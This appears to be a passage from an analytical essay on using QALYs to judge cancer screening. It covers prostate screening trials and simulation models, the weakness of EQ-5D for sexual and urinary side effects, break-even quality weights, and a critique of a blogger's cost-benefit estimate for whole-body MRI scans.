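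This suggests that an invitation does not make the average man's life noticeably worse, but it provides little information about the minority who have treatment. If each of the 27 extra diagnoses per 1,000 lowered a man's quality weight by 0.1, a serious loss, the average for all invited men would fall by only 0.0027, far too little for a survey of this size to detect.

Talala, Heinävaara and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term health-related quality of life among men with prostate cancer*, followed Finnish patients for up to 15 years after diagnosis. After ten years, patients in the screening group scored 78 and the control group 71 on a scale where 100 means no trouble with urination. Differences on the other scales were smaller or could have been due to chance. The researchers consider only differences above 10 points meaningful to patients, so the urination difference also falls short.

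Only 27% of eligible patients took part. More seriously, everyone in the study had been diagnosed with cancer. A man overdiagnosed through screening would have gone undiagnosed in the control group and would never have received the questionnaire. Comparing patients with other patients therefore cannot measure the harm he suffers from becoming a patient at all. The screening group also had a higher share of low-risk cancers (49% of respondents against 26%), which could make its average look better. Bennett and colleagues rate these results as low certainty.

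### Side effects that EQ-5D hardly registers

Bennett and colleagues found no eligible study that compared rates of incontinence or erectile problems with and without screening. The available figures come from men who had treatment. The UK National Screening Committee's *Prostate Cancer Screening Economic Model* (2026) gives these rates after six months:

| Problem | After surgery | After radiotherapy |
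|---|---|---|
| Any difficulty controlling the bladder | 71% | 38% |
| Moderate to severe incontinence | 19% | 6% |
| Moderate or severe erectile dysfunction | 66% | 48% |
| Moderate to severe bowel problems | 3% | 5% |

If surgeons operated on all 12 extra patients for each death prevented, about eight would have moderate or severe erectile dysfunction six months later, and two would have moderate to severe incontinence. Some would have had these problems even without surgery. Others would avoid them by choosing active surveillance, which means regular checks instead of immediate treatment. In the Finnish study, 21% of respondents in the screening group chose active surveillance.

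Newer methods may also reduce the harm. Bennett and colleagues describe a trial in which doctors who used MRI scans to decide where to take biopsies found 80 fewer insignificant cancers per 1,000 men than with standard biopsies. Nobody yet knows how this approach affects deaths.

To include the side effects in QALYs, an analyst needs a quality weight for them. EQ-5D, the usual source, has no question about sexual or urinary function. Iversen, Kirkeleit and colleagues (2026), in *Is EQ-5D-5L sensitive enough to detect treatment-related changes in health status*, gave 620 Norwegian patients EQ-5D and a specialised prostate questionnaire before treatment and about six months after it. On scales from 0 to 100, average sexual function fell from 65 to 27 and urinary control fell from 93 to 68. The EQ-5D weight fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. In a comparison group without cancer, it fell from 0.92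 to 0.91.

A fall of 0.02 is equivalent to losing about a week of full health each year. For the man in the earlier example, it would imply a weight of about 0.98 for life after treatment, which is above his threshold of 0.976, so he should accept screening if he wants to maximise QALYs. A small fall in one questionnaire score could therefore decide his choice, even though the score barely reflects the problems he is worried about.

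The EQ-5D result may be right, and men may not mind these problems much. Their answers about anxiety and depression did not change, which fits Kahneman's view that people adapt. The specialised questionnaire mostly measures what men can do, and a 38-point drop in sexual function does not show how many years of life a man would give up to avoid it. But the patients' social life also got worse by about 10 points out of 100 on a general cancer questionnaire. Changes in sexual function also had almost no correlation with changes in the EQ-5D weight (0.07), so the weight barely distinguishes a man who lost sexual function from one who did not.

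### Distress after a false positive

In the European trial, 28% of screened men had at least one positive result, and 89% of those went on to a biopsy. Only 24% of biopsies found cancer. These figures suggest that nearly one screened man in five had a biopsy that found no cancer.

There is much less evidence about how bad this was for them. Bennett and colleagues found no eligible study of false positives or of psychological effects. In *Effects of prostate cancer screening on health-related quality of life*, Vasarainen, Malmi and colleagues gave a general health questionnaire to men at different stages of the first Finnish screening round. All the men were in the screening group, so the study can compare stages but cannot show how the men would have felt without an invitation.

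The gap matters because false positives are common. With 190 of them per 1,000 men, the total loss would be 3.7 years of healthy life if each were as bad as losing a week in full health, and about 16 years if each were as bad as losing a month. The trial prevented 2.2 deaths per 1,000 men, so a loss of 16 years would offset about seven years of healthy life for each man saved.

### What any criterion needs from this evidence

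Nobody can tell which men are overdiagnosed, so researchers cannot interview them as a group and can only estimate how many there are. The estimates vary with the method. Talala and colleagues cite a range of 21–50% of screen-detected cancers. Bennett and colleagues report that the excess of diagnoses in the Finnish trial ranged from 2% to 15% depending on the men's year of birth, and rate this as very low certainty. The percentages have different denominators, which explains part of the gap.

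A man who rejects QALY maximisation still needs these figures. On a preference-based account, to form an informed preference about screening he needs to know the chance of avoiding death from cancer, the chance of needless treatment and what life is like afterwards. A hedonist needs the same probabilities and better evidence about how men feel while waiting for a biopsy result or living with incontinence.

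The gaps in EQ-5D are less of a problem for a man who chooses by his own preferences or uses his own quality weight, because he can look at the rates of erectile dysfunction and incontinence and decide how much they would matter to him. But he cannot work out from his own preferences how likely he is to be overdiagnosed.

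## Simulations that turn trial results into QALYs

A trial can't show what would have happened to a screened man without the test. In a microsimulation, researchers can simulate the same imaginary man's life with and without screening, and check whether the test saved his life, overdiagnosed him or made no difference. They can also follow everyone until death, while the European prostate screening trial has so far followed men for a median of 23 years. But the results depend on the researchers' assumptions about the disease and, for QALYs, on the quality weights they choose.

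### Inside a model of prostate screening

Some of the best-known estimates come from MISCAN, a computer model from Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam. Getaneh, Heijnsdijk and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of harms, benefits, and cost‐effectiveness of prostate cancer screening*, used it to compare 230 screening schedules for Dutch men. They went through roughly these steps:

1. They created ten million imaginary men aged 50 and used Dutch mortality tables to model deaths from causes other than prostate cancer.
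2. Some of the men developed prostate cancer. It could pass through 18 hidden states, which combine the stage of the tumour, how aggressive its cells look and whether it has spread. In any of these states, symptoms might reveal it.
3. For cancers that came to light through symptoms, they took survival from American records of 1983 to 1986, before PSA testing. They assumed that surgery or radiotherapy for a cancer that had not spread cut the death rate by 44%.
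4. They then added screening. In their model 80% of men attended, 90% of those with a high PSA level agreed to a biopsy, and a biopsy found 90% of cancers. The chance of a cure depended on how much earlier screening found the cancer.

Some of the model's inputs, such as how long a cancer stays hidden, cannot be observed, so the researchers adjusted them until the model's results matched the European trial and Dutch cancer records.

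To get QALYs, the researchers subtracted the quality lost because of screening from the life-years gained. The formula for the loss is

L = Σ (1 − uᵢ) × dᵢ × nᵢ

Here uᵢ is the quality weight for a health state, dᵢ is how many years it lasts, and nᵢ is the number of men in it. Σ means the sum over all the states. For example, the model gives a man a weight of 0.67 for the first two months after surgery and 0.77 for the next ten. He loses 0.33 × 2/12 plus 0.23 × 10/12, or about 0.247 QALYs, in the first year, so 41 men who have surgery lose about 10 QALYs in total.

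The weights come from *Quality-of-life effects of prostate-specific antigen screening* (Heijnsdijk, Wever and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study that used the same model. The table shows the losses these weights imply for one man, as listed in *Systematic Review of Cost-Effectiveness Models in Prostate Cancer* (Keeney, Thom and colleagues, 2022).

| Event or state | QALYs lost | Equivalent in full health |
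|---|---|---|
| Attending a PSA test | 0.0002 | 2 hours |
| Biopsy | 0.006 | 2 days |
| Receiving the diagnosis | 0.017 | 6 days |
| Surgery, first year | 0.247 | 90 days |
| Radiotherapy, first year | 0.228 | 83 days |
| Active surveillance, each year | 0.03 | 11 days |
| Life after treatment, each later year | 0.05 | 18 days |

Getaneh and colleagues applied the last of these losses until ten years after diagnosis. The loss is an average over men with and without side effects, so it may describe hardly any of them. If a third of treated men had a weight of 0.85 and the rest had no problems, the average would also be 0.95.

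### The 2012 estimate

Heijnsdijk and colleagues estimated what would happen if 1,000 men had a PSA test every year from age 55 to 69. Over their lifetimes, nine fewer men would die of prostate cancer, and 14 fewer would need palliative treatment, which relieves advanced cancer without curing it. The men would gain 73 life-years in total, or 56 QALYs after subtracting the loss of quality. On average, each man would gain about 27 days, or 20 quality-adjusted days.

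This estimate is now dated, because the researchers had only 11 years of results from the European trial and modelled a programme in which a high PSA level led to a biopsy without an MRI scan first.

*Overview of Prostate Cancer Screening Decision Models* (Lin, Petitti and Burda, 2018), a review for the US Preventive Services Task Force, reports that the programme would also lead to 247 more negative biopsies and 41 more men being treated for cancer. We can use these figures to roughly trace the 17-QALY difference between 73 and 56. The negative biopsies account for only 1.5 QALYs. The extra treatments take away about 10 QALYs in their first year and about 18 over the following nine, if the men live that long. The total loss is almost 30 QALYs, but preventing advanced cancer offsets some of it.

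The researchers also tried other quality weights. The gain rose from 56 QALYs to 97 with the weights most favourable to screening, and became a loss of 21 with the least favourable. Lin and colleagues note that the weight for life after treatment had a considerable effect. This is because the 41 extra men together spend up to 369 years in that state, so lowering its weight by 0.01 removes almost 4 QALYs. Lowering the weight for a biopsy by the same amount would make hardly any difference, because that state lasts only about three weeks.

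The model may still understate the harm of a biopsy. In their simulation of Norwegian breast screening, Groeneweg and colleagues treated a false positive as equivalent to losing 14 days in full health, rather than the two days used in this model. At that rate, the 247 negative biopsies would subtract 9.5 QALYs. The gap is odd because, according to Lin and colleagues, the weight for a prostate biopsy was extrapolated from studies of breast cancer.

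Getaneh and colleagues changed one weight at a time to see which schedule was best within a limit on the cost per QALY. They started with a test every three years from age 55 to 64. The weight for life after treatment again had the largest effect. With its lowest value, the best schedule stopped at age 61, and with its highest, men had a test every two years until 65. The weight for palliative treatment had the opposite effect, because the worse it is to live with advanced cancer, the more people gain by preventing it.

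D'Amico recommended PSA tests in *Screening for Prostate Cancer*, and read the range from −21 to 97 as depending on how each man values the health states. That is partly right, but few men would be at either end. To lose the most from screening, a man would have to find biopsies, surgery and side effects unusually bad and life with advanced cancer unusually bearable. Most men who hate being ill would dislike both the harms of screening and advanced cancer, so the two effects would partly cancel out.

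### Five more years of screening

Heijnsdijk and colleagues also modelled annual screening up to age 74. The life-years gained per 1,000 men rose from 73 to 82, but the QALYs gained stayed at 56 because the extra five years of tests reduced quality of life by the equivalent of nine healthy years.

Five more years of screening, until age 74, would extend a man's life by about three days on average but gain him no QALYs. He should continue if he wants to live as long as possible, but a QALY maximiser would be indifferent. A committee would likewise find the extra screening effective if it counted only life-years, but not if it counted QALYs.

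The harms grow relative to the benefits with age because older men have less time left in which a hidden cancer could cause symptoms. Lin and colleagues cite MISCAN estimates that 27% of the cancers found by a single test at age 55 are overdiagnosed, compared with 56% at 75. In Getaneh and colleagues' model, a single test gained the most QALYs at age 62 and caused a net loss at 69.

The exact tie at 56 QALYs also depends on the weights. If life after treatment were slightly better than the researchers assumed, the five extra years of screening would be worthwhile, and if it were slightly worse, they would be harmful. The formula gives full value to extra years lived without prostate cancer, although men in their eighties often have other illnesses. If those years had an average weight of 0.8, the 73 life-years would be worth about 58 QALYs even before subtracting the harm from screening.

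### Longer lives with fewer QALYs

The conflict between the two measures is older than the large trials. *Screening for prostate cancer* (Krahn, Mahoney and colleagues, 1994) compared PSA tests, ultrasound and physical examination for men between 50 and 70. PSA tests and ultrasound lengthened life on average but reduced quality-adjusted life expectancy. The weights came from time trade-offs done by urologists, cancer specialists and general physicians. Lin and colleagues call this way of finding weights obsolete, and the doctors may well have misjudged what their patients would say.

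A year later, *Prostate cancer screening* (1995) reached the same conclusion using weights from interviews with ten male patients who had never had prostate disease. Annual screening from age 50 raised life expectancy from 24.22 to 24.86 years but lowered expected QALYs from 24.14 to 23.47.

These figures are hard to believe. They imply that screening would lengthen the average man's life by almost eight months but also reduce its quality by the equivalent of about 16 months in full health. The 2012 estimate was a gain of 27 days and a quality loss equivalent to 6 days. No trial had reported when the two early models appeared, so the researchers had to guess how well screening and early treatment worked. Krahn and colleagues found that their conclusion was sensitive only to the assumed effectiveness of treatment. The conclusion of the 1995 model was also sensitive to how bad men thought impotence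 was.

Krahn and colleagues did suggest that some men might benefit. They thought that a man's other illnesses, attitude to risk and the value he places on sexual function could help identify these men.

### A break-even weight for one man

Wever, Hugosson and colleagues (2012), in *To be screened or not to be screened*, calculated how much quality of life a man could lose after diagnosis before screening became a bad choice, rather than choosing a weight and calculating the QALYs.

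In their model, 0.99% of screened men lived longer because of screening, by an average of 8.08 years. For 17.43% of men, screening brought the diagnosis forward by an average of 8.78 years. Averaged over all the men, screening led to 0.08 more years of life and 1.53 fewer years without a diagnosis, so each man spent 1.61 more years as a cancer patient.

If life after diagnosis has a weight of u, the expected gain is 0.08 − (1 − u) × 1.61 QALYs. The gain is zero when a man loses about 5% of his quality of life, close to the 4.8% that Wever and colleagues report. The table uses the rounded averages.

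| Average weight for life after diagnosis | Extra life (days) | Quality lost (healthy days) | Net result (healthy days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 0 | gain of 29 |
| 0.98 | 29 | 12 | gain of 17 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 29 | about 0 |
| 0.90 | 29 | 59 | loss of 30 |
| 0.80 | 29 | 118 | loss of 88 |

A man can use this threshold without accepting anyone else's quality weights, but he needs to average his expected loss over the whole period after diagnosis. If he expects to lose 20% of his quality of life for one year and nothing afterwards, his average loss is about 2% a year over the 8.78 years, so he should accept screening if he wants to maximise QALYs. The same is true if he trusts the Norwegian patients' EQ-5D scores, which fell by only 0.02 after treatment.

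The threshold is almost the same as the 0.95 that Heijnsdijk and colleagues used for life after treatment, yet they found a clear gain. The results differ mainly because Wever and colleagues applied the loss to every year after diagnosis, whereas Heijnsdijk and colleagues applied it only to treated men and only for ten years.

The table also shows how an average can hide opposite results. If half of all men would have a weight of 1 after diagnosis and the other half 0.90, screening everyone would achieve almost nothing on average. Screening only the first half would gain each man in it 29 days and spare each of the others a loss of 30. Wever and colleagues therefore suggest screening men who are more willing to accept the side effects.

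Such a spread is realistic. Lin and colleagues describe a San Diego survey in which 162 men aged 60 and over used standard gambles to value states connected with prostate cancer. Their weights for impotence ranged from 0 to 1, so at least one man considered it no better than being dead and at least one would take no risk to avoid it. For prostate surgery, the middle half of the weights ran from 0.56 to 0.90. Some of this variation could reflect different attitudes to risk, as with Amanda, whose caution raised her weight from 0.5 to 0.71.

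The 4.8% threshold is uncertain. When Wever and colleagues changed their assumptions about lead time, survival and cure rates, the break-even weight ranged from 0.833 to 0.991. A man with a weight of 0.90 should decline at one end of this range and accept at the other, even if he is sure of his preferences.

### When facts matter more than weights

Mühlberger, Boskovic and colleagues (2017), in *Benefits and harms of prostate cancer screening*, built their model to help individual men decide whether to be screened, so they did not discount later years. To allow for personal preferences, they multiplied the losses from impotence, incontinence and bowel problems by a number between 0, for a man who does not mind these side effects, and 2, for a man who minds them twice as much as average.

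For men at average risk of prostate cancer, declining the test was the best choice, even for a man who would not mind the side effects. Annual tests from age 55 to 69 lengthened life by 12.3 days on average but reduced quality-adjusted life by 11.2 days, and every other schedule also caused a loss.

The model's other deductions explain this surprising result. Annual screening led almost 12% of men to have treatment they would never have needed. Each of them lost about a quarter of a healthy year to the treatment, which averages about ten days over all the men screened. Screening also caused false alarms. The 12.3 extra days were worth fewer than 12.3 healthy days because the researchers allowed for the poorer health of older men.

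Preferences did matter for men whose family history doubled their lifetime chance of a prostate cancer diagnosis. At 55 or 60, annual screening was best for most of them, and the best option changed only for those who minded side effects about 50% more than average. At 65, annual screening was best for men who minded side effects less than average, and declining was best for the rest. So knowing how much a man minds side effects is most useful when his risk makes the benefits and harms nearly equal.

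This model and MISCAN share several quality weights and assumptions about cures, so the weights are unlikely to explain why their results differ. The researchers think the most likely reason is the number of hidden cancers. An earlier version of their model also showed a gain from screening. They then adjusted it to match autopsy studies, which find prostate cancer in many men who died of other causes, and assumed that screening could find these cancers too. Overdiagnosis rose to 76–84% of the cancers found by screening, compared with 42% in the 2012 estimate.

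The European trial gives some reason to think this is too pessimistic. In the model, four tests between 55 and 69 prevent 2.1 prostate cancer deaths per 1,000 men and produce 73 extra diagnoses, about 35 for each death prevented. After 23 years, screening in the trial had prevented 2.2 deaths per 1,000 men with 27 extra diagnoses, about 12 for each death prevented. Missed appointments, and private testing in the control group, would reduce both the deaths prevented and the extra diagnoses in the trial, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But Heijnsdijk and colleagues' estimate of five cancers detected for each death prevented looks optimistic compared with the trial's 12, even allowing for their annual tests and lifelong follow-up.

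Even models of the same population can produce very different estimates. Lin and colleagues report that three American-funded models, all fitted to US cancer records, gave overdiagnosis estimates of 23%, 28% and 42% of the cancers that screening found between 1988 and 2000.

Whether active surveillance improves the results of screening also depends on a man's risk. In Mühlberger and colleagues' model, men at average risk lost 11.2 quality-adjusted days from annual screening, and delaying treatment until the cancer looked more aggressive reduced that loss to 4.9 days. Men with a family history gained 13 days from screening, but delaying treatment reduced that gain to 9.5 days because their cancers progressed faster and some became incurable while doctors waited.

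For breast screening, the main factual dispute is about whether it reduces total deaths. In *Quality‐of‐life effects of screening mammography in Norway*, Zahl, Kalager and colleagues (2019) objected that earlier QALY studies had assumed each breast cancer death prevented meant one fewer death overall, although no trial had shown a fall in total deaths. One of the researchers, Erik Nord, is a long-standing critic of QALYs. They simulated 100,000 women screened every two years from age 50 to 69 and 100,000 unscreened women, and followed both groups to age 85.

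On the totals from Groeneweg and colleagues, screening would cause a net loss of 465 QALYs per 100,000 women, or just under two healthy days each, if it did not lengthen life at all. But the model estimated a gain of 7,284 life-years, and screening would break even if only 6% of them were real. With these weights, a critic who argues that screening does net harm has to show that nearly all of the estimated gain is not real. The critic would have to disprove less of it if the weights also understate the harm of overdiagnosis.

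### The same weights in many models

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems when they share inputs. Keeney and colleagues reviewed 22 models of new ways to test for prostate cancer, of which 19 used QALYs. Nine of the 19 used quality-of-life weights from Heijnsdijk and colleagues, who had collected them from a registry and from studies in different countries that used different methods. None of the 22 came with the recommended detail about how the researchers had searched for weights and why they chose them.

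Models other than these nine, including that of Getaneh and colleagues, also use the same source. Mühlberger and colleagues calculated their losses for biopsy and treatment from it. *The cost-effectiveness of prostate cancer screening using the Stockholm3 test*, a Swedish study of a blood test that follows up a raised PSA level, also cites it, but multiplies the weights by general-population weights to allow for other illnesses. *Cost effectiveness analysis of prostate cancer screening strategies in Germany* describes the doubtful relevance of its weights to Germans as a key limitation.

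Borrowing weights is understandable because few studies have measured them for every stage from the first test to death, and it also makes results easier to compare. But if the weight of 0.95 for life after treatment is too high, most of these models overestimate the benefit of screening.

A model with different weights can give a very different result. Lin and colleagues describe an American model by Roth and colleagues that took nearly all its weights from the San Diego survey. In that model, screening followed by immediate treatment lengthened life but reduced QALYs, unless doctors did biopsies only at a PSA level above 10, about three times the usual threshold in Europe. Schedules that increased QALYs gained only 0.002 to 0.005 per man, or about one to two days. The result depended most on the weight for living with an untreated cancer, but Roth and colleagues did not publish the details.

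Models of breast screening have similar problems. *Simulation modeling for stratified breast cancer screening* (Arnold, 2017) reviewed 18 models of screening adjusted to a woman's risk. Only three showed no sign of possible bias from their costs, quality weights or coverage of the stages of care.

Researchers usually check these simulations with a sensitivity analysis, in which they change the inputs and see whether the conclusion changes. This can show that an uncertain weight does not matter. In Getaneh and colleagues' model, for example, the same schedule stayed best in 77% of the tests. But sometimes a small effect changes the result. Keeney and colleagues mention a British model in which a loss of 0.035 for the anxiety of having a high PSA level and an undiagnosed cancer changed which biopsy method was the best value.

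However, researchers can test only the values they think to try. For 13 of the 19 QALY models in Keeney and colleagues' review, researchers did not report how uncertain the weights were. Changing one weight at a time also misses combinations, such as when a man minds both incontinence and surveillance. Lin and colleagues recommend varying two or three weights together. Even then, the calculation adds up separate periods of life, so no choice of weights would represent a man for whom a second cancer scare is far worse than the first.

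Lin and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the weights is too limited for QALYs to help much in balancing the benefits and harms of PSA screening. This is a fair criticism of any single total, such as 56 QALYs per 1,000 men. It applies less to a break-even weight, because a man can compare that weight with his own view of life after treatment. The comparison is useful only if the model is roughly right about how often screening saves a life and how often it finds a harmless cancer.

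## One person's calculation for a whole-body MRI scan

Some clinics sell whole-body MRI scans to healthy people who hope to find cancer early. The scanner uses magnets and radio waves to make pictures of the body, usually from the head to the middle of the thighs. No randomised trial has compared people who have these scans with people who do not. A buyer who wants to maximise her QALYs must therefore rely on studies that counted suspicious findings and cancers, and guess how many of those cancers were worth finding. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander attempted this calculation in June 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should People Avoid Whole-Body Screening Info?*

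### The estimate line by line

Alexander estimates that 680 of every 1,000 people scanned get a clear result. Another 300 have a mildly worrying finding and go for more tests. The remaining 20 have an alarming finding and an immediate biopsy. The biopsies find a serious disease, usually cancer, in ten people, and four of these live longer and healthier lives because it was found. The extra tests eventually help another four people in the same way. These eight people gain an average of 4 QALYs each.

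| Per 1,000 people scanned | QALYs | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 people helped, 4 QALYs each | +32 | – | – |
| 1,000 scans | – | 3,000 | $2.0 million |
| 300 people followed up, losing 0.01 QALYs each to anxiety and 0.005 to side effects of tests | −4.5 | 3,000 | $0.6 million |
| 20 biopsies, losing 0.05 QALYs each | −1 | 200 | $0.1 million |
| Total | +26.5 | 6,200 | $2.7 million |

Alexander rounds the harm to 5 QALYs and deducts another 2 for the lost hours, which leaves a net gain of 25 at a cost of $108,000 per QALY. American health economists usually consider $100,000 per QALY good value, and some accept $150,000, so the scan is borderline.

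The scan looks better for someone rich enough not to care about its price. She gains an average of 0.025 QALYs, or about nine days in full health, but hardly anyone gains that amount. Of every 1,000 buyers, eight gain years, about 310 lose a little from tests and worry, and the rest lose only an afternoon.

With these figures, ignoring minor findings to reduce the harm would be a mistake, because following up 300 people gains 16 QALYs and loses 4.5. It would make sense only if each person followed up lost more than about 0.05 QALYs, or 19 days in full health. Even then, the clinic would have to avoid telling patients about these findings, because a woman who knows about a spot on her liver may worry even if nobody investigates it. An Astral Codex Ten reader who works in genetics says that laboratories already withhold most incidental findings from genome sequencing.

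### How wrong the estimate could be

Alexander calls his figures order-of-magnitude guesses. He got most of them by asking an AI research tool to extract them from studies he considers unsatisfactory. He also makes several assumptions that favour the scan:

- Learning that you have a harmless cancer does you no harm.
- After enough tests, doctors can always tell which cancers need treatment.
- Ordinary doctors follow up findings as carefully as doctors in studies do.
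- The buyer has one scan. Most buyers come back every year, and later scans find only what has appeared since the last one.

Other simplifications could make the estimate too high or too low. It leaves out diseases other than cancer, which could add both benefits and false alarms. It also applies to people in their early fifties, the median age in the studies. If younger buyers had a fifth of that group's chance of benefiting but the same chance of a false alarm, the benefit would be 6.4 QALYs per 1,000 people, slightly less than the 7 deducted for harm and lost time.

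#### Anxiety and biopsies

The average loss for each person followed up would have to be about 0.1 QALYs to cancel the gain, instead of the 0.015 in the table. That equals losing 37 days of full health or, by the British time trade-off weights, eight months of moderate anxiety for each of the 300 people. Alexander reports that 29% of people with uncertain findings have moderate or severe distress. If that 29% were the only people affected, they would have to stay moderately anxious for a little over two years.

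Some readers of Astral Codex Ten thought even 0.01 QALYs was too much to subtract for anxiety, since they would not give up three or four days of life to avoid a few months of worry. The newest evidence is from Prenuvo, which sells the scans. It surveyed some of its customers about 14 months after their scans, and 92.3% reported no anxiety about a false alarm, according to Imaging Technology News' *Research* (2026). Of the 17 people who reported anxiety, 13 still thought the scan was worth it. But only people with a worrying finding can have a false alarm. If 30% of those surveyed had a worrying finding, the 17 were about a quarter of that group, which is close to Alexander's 29%.

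The number of biopsies is also uncertain. *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program* (Kierans, Hentel and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which between 2% and 22% of people had a biopsy, depending on the study. Alexander assumes 2%. At 22%, biopsies would take away 11 QALYs per 1,000 people instead of 1, and the price would rise to well over $200,000 per QALY, though the scan would still produce a net gain in QALYs.

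#### Needless treatment

In *Why you should NOT get a whole body MRI*, the oncologist Vinay Prasad argues that the scan is a bad idea even if it and all the follow-up are free. He describes tumours that have already spread by the time any scan can find them, so finding them early only means more treatment. Under a microscope, these look the same as overdiagnosed cancers and cancers found in time to cure, so patients with any of the three get the same surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy. If Prasad is right, doctors cannot sort cancers in the way Alexander assumes.

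Alexander's figures imply that doctors find cancer in 14 of every 1,000 people scanned and that eight of them benefit from the diagnosis. This is a very high success rate compared with the European prostate trial, in which screening produced about 12 extra diagnoses for each death it prevented. The table shows the results if the scan helps fewer people. The last column assumes that each of the other patients diagnosed with cancer loses 0.7 QALYs to treatment, roughly what the prostate models assume for surgery and the nine years after it.

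| People helped, out of 14 with cancer | Net QALYs per 1,000 if the other cancers do no harm | Net QALYs per 1,000 if each of the others loses 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 | 21 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −7 |
| 1 | −3 | −12 |

The last column is somewhat too pessimistic, because some of these patients would have needed treatment soon anyway. Still, treating six people needlessly would not cancel the benefit to eight others. The estimate depends much more on whether the scan would help as many as eight people, and there is little evidence for that. The cancers that whole-body scans find most often are in the prostate, kidney, lung and thyroid, and some of these are known for being overdiagnosed. Kierans and colleagues report that when South Korea began screening healthy people's thyroids with ultrasound, diagnoses of thyroid cancer rose 15-fold but deaths did not fall.

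People can also have surgery for something that is not cancer. After a mountain bike crash, one Astral Codex Ten reader had a scan that showed a growth on a kidney. A biopsy was inconclusive, so the reader paid a surgeon to remove the growth, which turned out not to be cancer. The reader is still unsure whether this was the right decision.

Being rich may increase this risk, because a private doctor who charges for each procedure may find it easy to persuade a wealthy patient to have one more. Alexander thinks the scan might be mildly good for a wealthy buyer who stays calm and refuses needless treatment, but suspects that fewer people fit this description than think they do.

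### The 899-hour argument

According to Alexander, a buyer who ignores the scan's price gives up 6.2 hours on average and gains about 210 hours of life. Even if she spends half of those on sleep or pointless work, she gets 105 good hours. This sounds like an excellent trade, but he worries that the same reasoning would also support conclusions that seem wrong.

He imagines a procedure with a 5% chance of catching a disease that would otherwise shorten your life by four years. On average it adds 0.2 years, or about 900 good hours. It therefore seems rational to spend up to 899 hours on it, or an hour at the doctor's every weekday for more than three years. Most people would call someone who did this a hypochondriac.

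The limit of 899 hours does not follow from QALYs alone. A healthy woman in a waiting room is still in full health, so her time there has a weight of 1 and she loses no QALYs. Strictly, a QALY maximiser should spend any number of hours in waiting rooms for the smallest gain in life expectancy. Alexander avoids this result by counting the hours as if she were dead, which is an addition to the QALY method. Anyone who thinks she loses something by waiting must accept that a year's value depends partly on what a person does with it, and so must reject QALYs as a complete measure of what is good for her.

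Once we count time separately, most replies to the argument only correct the calculation. One reply is that people usually give up the hours they would miss least, which are worth less than their average hour. A woman who goes for a scan might miss some television or take an afternoon of sick leave. If she died four years early, she would lose dull afternoons too, but also weddings, holidays and time with her grandchildren. Similarly, some Astral Codex Ten readers say waiting is nothing like being dead, because they can bring a book.

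Both points are sensible, but they make the puzzle worse. If an hour at the clinic is only half as bad as losing an average good hour, our imaginary patient should be willing to spend 1,800 hours there. Each extra hour she gives up is more valuable than the last, which helps explain why an hour every weekday is harder to spare than an afternoon. But an hour every weekday is less than 5% of her waking time, and most people waste more than that.

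Other corrections make the procedure less attractive. A one-hour appointment can take her three hours with travel and waiting. Short interruptions can also use up more time than they last, since some people cannot settle to anything in the two hours before a short phone call. If each appointment uses up three hours, she should accept at most 300 of them, or about two a week for three years. The effect of interruptions also casts doubt on adding up hours at all, because it means that the value of an hour depends on the hours around it, so additive separability fails even within a single day.

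Readers also objected that there are many ways to die, and nobody can spend 899 hours on preventing each. A woman who avoids cancer might be hit by a bus the next day. A careful estimate of the four years would already account for other causes of death, but the limit on her time is a real problem for the argument. Alexander mentions exercise and cooking healthy food as better uses of an hour a day. Giving up 899 hours to gain 900 is a poor choice if the same hours at the gym would gain more. A QALY maximiser can therefore refuse the procedure even if it offers a net gain, because she is looking for the best option.

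The remaining possibility is that people are biased. Alexander says that only about half of people go for regular check-ups, which take an hour a year and, he thinks, probably have effects nearly as large as a scan's. If their reluctance is irrational, it is a bad reason to discourage them from having an MRI scan that they are eager to have. But several readers doubted that check-ups do much for healthy young adults, in which case skipping them is not irrational. Those readers also said that doctors in Britain and the Netherlands do not offer check-ups every year.

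A woman might also accept every figure and still be reluctant to have the scan because she does not want a life organised around avoiding death. On a preference-based account, that preference helps determine what is good for her, so it gives her a reason to reject QALY maximisation and is not a bias to overcome.

None of this gives her much reason to refuse a single scan. She would spend 6.2 hours on appointments to gain 105, so she should decline only if each hour of appointments would be as bad as losing 17 good hours. Doubts about whether she would gain 105 hours are far more serious.

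### The scan in micromorts

Few people have a feel for how much 0.025 QALYs is worth. Entropic Thoughts' *A full body MRI earns you a year of smoking* converts the figure into micromorts, or one-in-a-million risks of death. Global health organisations typically describe 27 QALYs as a life saved. A life is a million micromorts, so one QALY is about 37,000 micromorts and the scan is worth about 926. A buyer should then take as much trouble to get a scan as she would to avoid the danger of a year of smoking, two BASE jumps or 10,000 km on a motorcycle.

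The weak point is the figure of 27 QALYs, which comes from worldwide averages. Entropic Thoughts suggests about 30,000 micromorts per QALY for rich countries, which would reduce the scan's value to 750 micromorts. The right rate for one person depends on how many QALYs she would lose by dying today. A gain of 0.025 QALYs, or about nine days in full health, is worth 500 micromorts to someone with 50 QALYs left but about 3,100 to someone with 8 left, because it is a larger share of what remains.

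The conversion also assumes risk neutrality. A BASE jumper risks losing all their remaining years, while a person who declines the scan has a small chance of losing about four. Someone as cautious as Amanda, whose utility is the square root of her QALYs, would give more weight to the jumper's risk. If she had 27 QALYs left, she would value the scan at only about 490 micromorts.

### What doctors advise

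The American College of Radiology's *ACR Statement on Screening Total Body MRI* finds too little evidence to recommend the scans to people without symptoms, risk factors or a relevant family history. CFPCLearn's *Whole-Body MRI for Cancer Screening*, a summary by Canadian doctors for family physicians, concludes that doctors should not encourage the scans. In the reviews it cites, up to 30% of people needed more tests and 1.1–1.6% had a confirmed cancer, but no study had measured deaths.

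Some radiologists think elective whole-body MRI scans are likely to cause harm, as well as lacking evidence of benefit. Page's *Doctors urge caution regarding elective MRI scans* summarises an editorial in which Matthew Davenport and Scott Reeder give the example of a trial of ovarian screening. The screening found cancer in 212 women and led to needless surgery for more than 1,000 others, without reducing deaths.

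A clear scan can also be misleading. Brian Dontchos, a breast radiologist, says in Fred Hutch's *Pricey whole-body MRIs don’t add up* that the breast images are often inadequate, because the patient lies on her back and gets no contrast dye. If she skips her mammogram because of a good result, she could miss out on a better-tested method. Alexander's estimate does not include this risk.

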